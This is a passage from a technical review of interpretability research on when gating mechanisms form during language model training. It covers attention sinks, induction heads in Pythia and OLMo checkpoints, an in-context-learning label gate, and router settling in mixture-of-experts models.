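A more direct test would start with a run in which the loss fell sharply. The researcher would keep the finished network and train a new one from the same starting parameters, on the same sequences in the same order. At every step, the finished network would process the same sequences as the new one, and its layer-1 keys would replace the new network's. The rest of the new network would train as usual. In other runs, the finished network would supply the queries instead, or both the keys and the queries.

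Using the same starting parameters matters because two networks can represent the same information differently. When Singh and colleagues gave a network a first layer that was already trained, the network learned much faster if that layer came from a run with the same seed.

The step at which the loss completes half its fall would show whether the fall had moved:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
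|---|---|
| Only the keys bring the fall forward | The network was waiting for the rule for storing. |
| Only the queries bring it forward | The network was waiting for the rule for reading. |
| Either one brings it forward | The two rules were waiting for each other. |
| The plateau stays even with both | Something else held learning back, perhaps the comparison of symbols. |

Finished keys contain more than the instruction to store or ignore. They also contain the register and perhaps a preference for recent steps, so layer 0 no longer has to collect this information. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with keys that the finished network computes after every instruction has been changed to "store". If these shorten the plateau just as much, the lack of input gating did not prolong it. Keys from an unrelated sequence would be a further control, since they are just as stable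 but contain nothing useful about the current sequence.

The researcher would also have to run the patching tests on the new network to rule out a new route like subtracting wrong labels. For input gating, this means supplying keys that the finished network computes from the corrupted sequence and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

Delaying the gate would be a stronger test than supplying it. For the first part of training, the researcher could supply keys without the instruction or the register, and then let the network use its own keys. If forming the gate causes the fall in loss, longer delays should postpone the gate and the fall by similar amounts. The network might compensate for the supplied keys, for instance by carrying the instruction in its values, so the researcher would still need the patching tests.

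The runs that never developed a clear gate would be especially informative. Some of the 20 networks in the Brown study learned gradually and scored poorly on the patching tests. They have no finished keys to reuse, but a researcher could fix their layer-1 attention weights so that each answer reads from the step that holds the right symbol. If a network that normally improves gradually then showed a sudden fall in loss, the missing gate would be a good explanation for its slow start. If it learned quickly but without a plateau, as the clamped induction circuits did, the sudden fall in other runs would more likely come from the need to learn several parts together.

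## Whether gates can be dated in large language models

Clamping experiments require training the same network many times. Few researchers can afford that with a large language model, so they mostly study the checkpoints that developers publish, usually from a single run. The loss curve is also less informative than a toy network's, because a language model learns thousands of skills at once. If a new gate adds 2 to the log-probability of the right token, but only for one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by 0.002. In the smallest Pythia model that Dahiya and Blondin studied, the loss on ordinary text fell by that much every 17 steps, on average, between steps 1,000 and 10,000. A gate could easily form in such a model without visibly changing the curve, so researchers look for it in the attention heads instead.

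### Heads that rest on the first token

In many trained language models, some heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. A head's softmax weights have to sum to 1, so the sink takes up attention that would otherwise go to other tokens. The first token's value vector is usually small, so a head that attends to little else adds almost nothing to the model's internal state, and the sink works as the closed position of a gate.

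Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in layer 16 of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that opens or closes depending on the kind of text. It is closed on Wikipedia prose, where it attends mostly to the first token, and open on GitHub code, where it attends to other tokens. Setting its output to zero raised the loss a lot on code and barely changed it on prose, so the model's predictions depend on the head when it is open. The test compares whole kinds of text, so it does not isolate the cue that opens the head. Outside researchers can't date this gate because Meta has not published checkpoints from Llama 2's training.

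To see how such heads develop, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters. After any of three trigger characters, the correct next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. After other characters, it depended only on the current one. The head learned to attend to the preceding character at triggers and to the first token otherwise. Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but the first token's logit kept growing and its value kept shrinking long afterwards, so the gate was still closing more tightly when the loss could barely fall any further.

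A simplified version of the network explains the slow finish. When the head should be closed, attention to other tokens only disturbs the prediction. As the first token's logit, α, grows, the disturbance shrinks, and so does the pressure to reduce it further:

rate of change of α ∝ *e*^(−2α)

This gives α ≈ ½ log *t*, where *t* is the training time. The logit never stops growing, so the gate has no natural completion date. If the other *M* tokens all have a logit of 0, the first token's share of the attention is, leaving out a constant,

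*e*^α / (*e*^α + *M*) = √*t* / (√*t* + *M*)

The share passes one half when √*t* equals *M*, so testing the same head on a text ten times as long would multiply its date by 100.

The sink seems to require softmax. When the researchers replaced softmax with a function that does not force the attention weights to sum to 1, the network learned the task without forming a sink.

They then looked for the same development in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used checkpoints every 500 steps up to step 10,000, and every 50,000 steps after step 50,000. Their test text was "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." Early in training, the heads in layer 24 came to put at least 90% of their attention, on average, on the first token and the full stop. The values of those tokens shrank mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Measuring attention therefore gives an earlier date for the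 closed state than measuring values does. Neither measurement shows when the heads learned their gating policy, because one short text is not enough to tell whether they open for the right input.

A sink is not a reliable sign that a head is closed. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scores for spotting inactive heads in 14 finished models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score picked out, and measured how many they could zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, within 1% of its original level. They could zero 4.6% of heads on average when they picked them by attention to the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best of the other scores for each model, usually one based on the size of a head's output. The gap was especially wide in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model,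 at 0.4% against 8.3%. The size of the heads' outputs would therefore be a better measure than the number of sinks for following gates through OLMo-2 checkpoints.

### Induction heads and sinks in three models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* is the broadest attempt to determine when such heads form during training. In it, Yongzhong Xu followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu mentions ten checkpoints per model, but the main list has nine each for Pythia and OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

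At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In each sequence, a token A occurs once, followed by a token B, and then A returns at the end. An induction head should attend from the second A to B. For every head, Xu calculated

selectivity = (attention to the target) / (average attention to the other positions)

and counted the head as an induction head if its selectivity for B was at least 50. For sinks, the target is the first token and the threshold is 30. These thresholds are lower than they sound. With 255 other positions, a head reaches a selectivity of 30 when it puts about 11% of its attention on the first token, and a selectivity of 50 takes only 16%.

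The first checkpoints at which each model passed two milestones were:

| Model | Three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens |

Each of these dates is the end of an interval. Pythia's induction heads, for example, formed between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. OLMoE's date of 20 billion tokens is only an upper limit, because that is its earliest published checkpoint.

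Xu concludes that induction heads and sinks form in separate events in OLMo and OLMoE, the later one after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as the earlier. This ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares the start of one event with the midpoint of the other. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, 3.5% of the heads were already sinks, so both kinds of head may have begun to form before then, in either order. The evidence is stronger for OLMo, whose main counts show three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and no sinks until after 52 billion, although Xu elsewhere dates the first sink to 10 billion.

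Sinks also appear at different times in different layers. In all three models, the first two layers never contained a sink. Sinks appeared first around the middle of the network and spread outwards. OLMoE had some in its middle layers at 20 billion tokens, but layer 2 did not get one until about 2,500 billion. A date taken from a single layer, as in the study of layer 24 in OLMo-7B, can therefore be far off for the rest of the model.

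There were signs of change before the induction heads passed the screen. Xu measured how varied each head's output was across the test sequences, using

participation ratio = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the output's variation along direction *i*. The ratio is 1 if the output varies along only one direction and 10 if it varies equally along ten. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. Its selectivity was still below 4 at 1.07 billion tokens and had reached 172 at the next checkpoint, 6.3 billion. The head was evidently changing early, but a varied output is not specific to induction. Heads with quite different roles also have high ratios, so the early rise does not show that the parts of an induction circuit were in place.

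### The jump in OLMo

In OLMo 1B, sinks rose from 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint studied. This is the most striking change in Xu's data, and Xu calls it a sharp phase transition, in contrast to a gradual rise in the other two models. But the two checkpoints are 70,000 training steps apart, so the 161 new sinks could have appeared within 1,000 steps or at a steady pace throughout.

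The contrast with the other models also depends on how one measures speed. These are average rates over an interval in which sinks were spreading quickly in each model:

| Model | Interval (billion tokens) | Share of heads that are sinks | Points gained per billion tokens | Points gained per doubling of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6–21 | 11% to 30% | 1.3 | 11 |
| OLMo 1B | 117–264 | 7% to 70% | 0.4 | 54 |
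| OLMoE | 20–104 | 4% to 42% | 0.5 | 17 |

Per token, OLMo's sinks spread about as fast as OLMoE's and more slowly than Pythia's. The spread in OLMo looks sudden because it happened late in training, when Xu's checkpoints, spaced roughly by doublings, were far apart. The pace did rise to about four times that of the preceding interval, and its peak could have been much higher than the average. But these data do not show that OLMo changed abruptly and the others gradually. They also cover only one training run per model, so a difference between OLMo and OLMoE need not come from OLMoE's experts.

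### The heads in the circuit change

Closer checkpoints would not settle which heads the date should refer to. Xu screened every head afresh at each checkpoint and compared the first induction circuit with the final one:

overlap = (heads in both circuits) / (heads in either circuit)

The overlap between the early and final circuits is the number of heads they share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. For example, circuits of five and four heads that share two have an overlap of 2/7, or 0.29. The overlap is 0.29 in OLMoE and 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMo, it is low because other heads joined later. In OLMoE and Pythia, some of the strongest early heads also dropped out. The selectivity of the top two in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

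For OLMo alone, this leaves at least three possible dates. Two of the three final heads passed the screen at 10 billion tokens. Three heads, not necessarily the final ones, passed at 23 billion. All three final heads passed only at 3,048 billion, the end of training. The ability was present long before then, so a researcher has to say whether the date refers to the function or to the particular heads that end up performing it.

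Xu removed the heads that dropped out to test whether they still mattered. In Pythia, removing them lowered accuracy on the artificial sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but made no real difference at the end, when these heads had become sinks. In OLMoE, accuracy fell by 10.3 points at first and still fell by 4.0 at the end. Its two strongest early heads had changed roles within the circuit and now attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model find what came after it.

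Another OLMoE head had performed this function all along but never passed the induction screen. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The screen therefore misses some heads that the answer depends on, and it can count a head's change of role as the loss of a mechanism. These figures are noisy because the finished models got only 4% to 5% of the artificial sequences right.

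### A gate that holds back a label

Induction heads show that a model can fetch earlier text, but not that it controls when to do so. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a gate that provides this control. They gave language models a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and then an unlabelled sentence. In fully trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the position of each label holds both the label and the class of the preceding sentence. Later heads match the class through their keys and read the label through their values. The class therefore works as an address, like a register's name in the memory task.

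Whether the model uses this memory depends partly on whether any label has occurred twice. If every label is different, many of the reading heads attend mostly to the first token, and the model often gives no label. If a label repeats, a signal at the end of the prompt lowers the first token's score, so the heads attend more to the labels. In a made-up example, two matching labels each have a score of 2, two other labels each have 0, and the first token has 5. Softmax then gives the first token 90% of the attention and the two matching labels 9% together. Lowering the first token's score to 1.75 reduces its share to 26% and raises the matching labels' share to 66%.

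The researchers tested the signal in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model. In three reading heads, adding it to prompts without a repeated label lowered the first token's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65. A random signal of the same size changed it by at most 0.2. Removing the added signal from the queries of 20 reading heads undid only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer. The rest of the effect reaches the answer by other routes, so a researcher who tracked only these heads during training would miss much of the gate.

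To see in what order the parts appear, Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B, with 30 prompts of each kind:

| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that has repeated | by 21 billion tokens | by 42 billion tokens |
| Usually withholds a label when none has repeated | between 315 and 839 billion tokens | by 42 billion tokens |
| Chooses the label by the class of the sentence, even when none has repeated | never | by 630 billion tokens |

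In the 1B model, 60% to 73% of the prompts without a repeated label still got one at the first three checkpoints, compared with 3% to 17% at the last three. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the change could have been sudden or slow within an interval of more than 500 billion tokens.

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit assembles in a fixed order, but each half of that order was observed in only one model. Copying came before withholding in the 1B model, while the 7B model already did both at its first checkpoint. Withholding came before choice by class in the 7B model, but the 1B model never learned to choose by class. The order is plausible, because a model has nothing to withhold until it can copy, but two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

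A model could withhold a label without using the gate found in Qwen. In Qwen, the heads that detect repeated labels help to open the gate. Removing such heads from the finished 1B model made it give a label on 73% of the prompts without a repeat, up from 17%, as if the heads had been suppressing labels. The early 7B model changed in the same direction, while the finished 7B model behaved like Qwen. As with the choice of names in Pythia, the same intervention can have opposite effects at different stages of training. The 1B model's answers changed between 315 and 839 billion tokens, but the mechanism behind that change may not be the one in Qwen.

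Gao and Gao also trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters from scratch on an artificial version of the task. In six runs, the label was always predictable from the examples, whether or not any label had repeated. All six networks learned the task abruptly, between steps 8,000 and 30,000, and none developed the gate. In five further runs, the right label was unpredictable whenever no label had repeated, so looking it up did not help in those cases. Four of these networks learned the task, and all four developed a signal for repetition that affected their answers.

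In two of the four networks, pushing this signal towards "no repeat" cut the preference for the right label, measured in log-probability, from about 9 to about 1. A random push of the same size left it at 6 or 7. Like the control tasks of Soni and colleagues, this shows that a network learns a gate when its training data make one useful. Six networks also improved abruptly without a gate, which is direct evidence against treating abrupt improvement as a sign of one.

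### Routers, whose choices are on record

Mixture-of-experts models have built-in gates, so a researcher can log which experts the routers select at every checkpoint. These logs provide little information about attention, but they show whether a gate is easier to date when its location is known.

*OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced the model of that name, compares the router's choices at each checkpoint with those at the end of training:

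router saturation = (experts chosen for a token both now and at the end) / (experts chosen for a token)

averaged over many tokens. OLMoE chooses 8 of 64 experts, so random choices would already give 12.5%. After 40% of training, saturation was as high as about 80%, and later layers had settled earlier than the first ones. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar course for another family of models, with a steep rise in the first few thousand steps and more than 70% agreement in most layers by the middle of training. Agreement was higher for a token's top-ranked expert than for all eight, so even the number of experts that a researcher counts affects the date.

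The router's design also affects how quickly it settles. In *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025), routers that scored each expert separately and then scaled the scores to sum to 1 settled faster than routers that used softmax.

Saturation, like other measures of resemblance to the finished network, tends to rise during training however quickly the router settles. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared consecutive checkpoints and still found that routing settled early in models of several sizes. Their measure is not biased towards the end of training, but its results depend on the gap between checkpoints, since a longer gap leaves more time for choices to change. They also suggest that when routing settles early, each expert trains on a small and nearly fixed share of the tokens, which may be why these models overfit more when their training data repeat.

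Other measures give OLMoE's routers quite different dates. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) measures the correlation between a router's score for an expert and the strength of the response inside that expert. One version of this correlation rose until step 20,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and then declined. Another was already close to its peak at step 5,000, the first checkpoint examined. Both were at or near their peaks long before the routers had settled on their final choices.

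Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, found that OLMoE's routing kept changing after the loss had levelled off. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and selected training texts on which the loss had become low and stable. For each text, they listed the most heavily used experts in every layer, in order of weight, and counted how many edits it took to turn one text's list into another's. After the loss on those texts had stopped falling, the lists grew more alike, most of all in the early layers, although they grew less alike in the last layer.

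These findings are compatible with early settling. If a router changes the order of its experts in a layer from 3, 1, 5 to 3, 5, 1, saturation stays at 100%, but the list has changed. Li and colleagues also report that the similarity of the lists tracked scores on standard benchmarks much more closely than the loss did, with correlations stronger than 0.9. With at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence that the routing caused the better scores. The evidence that routing can change while the loss stays flat is firmer, since they observed this on texts chosen for their flat loss.
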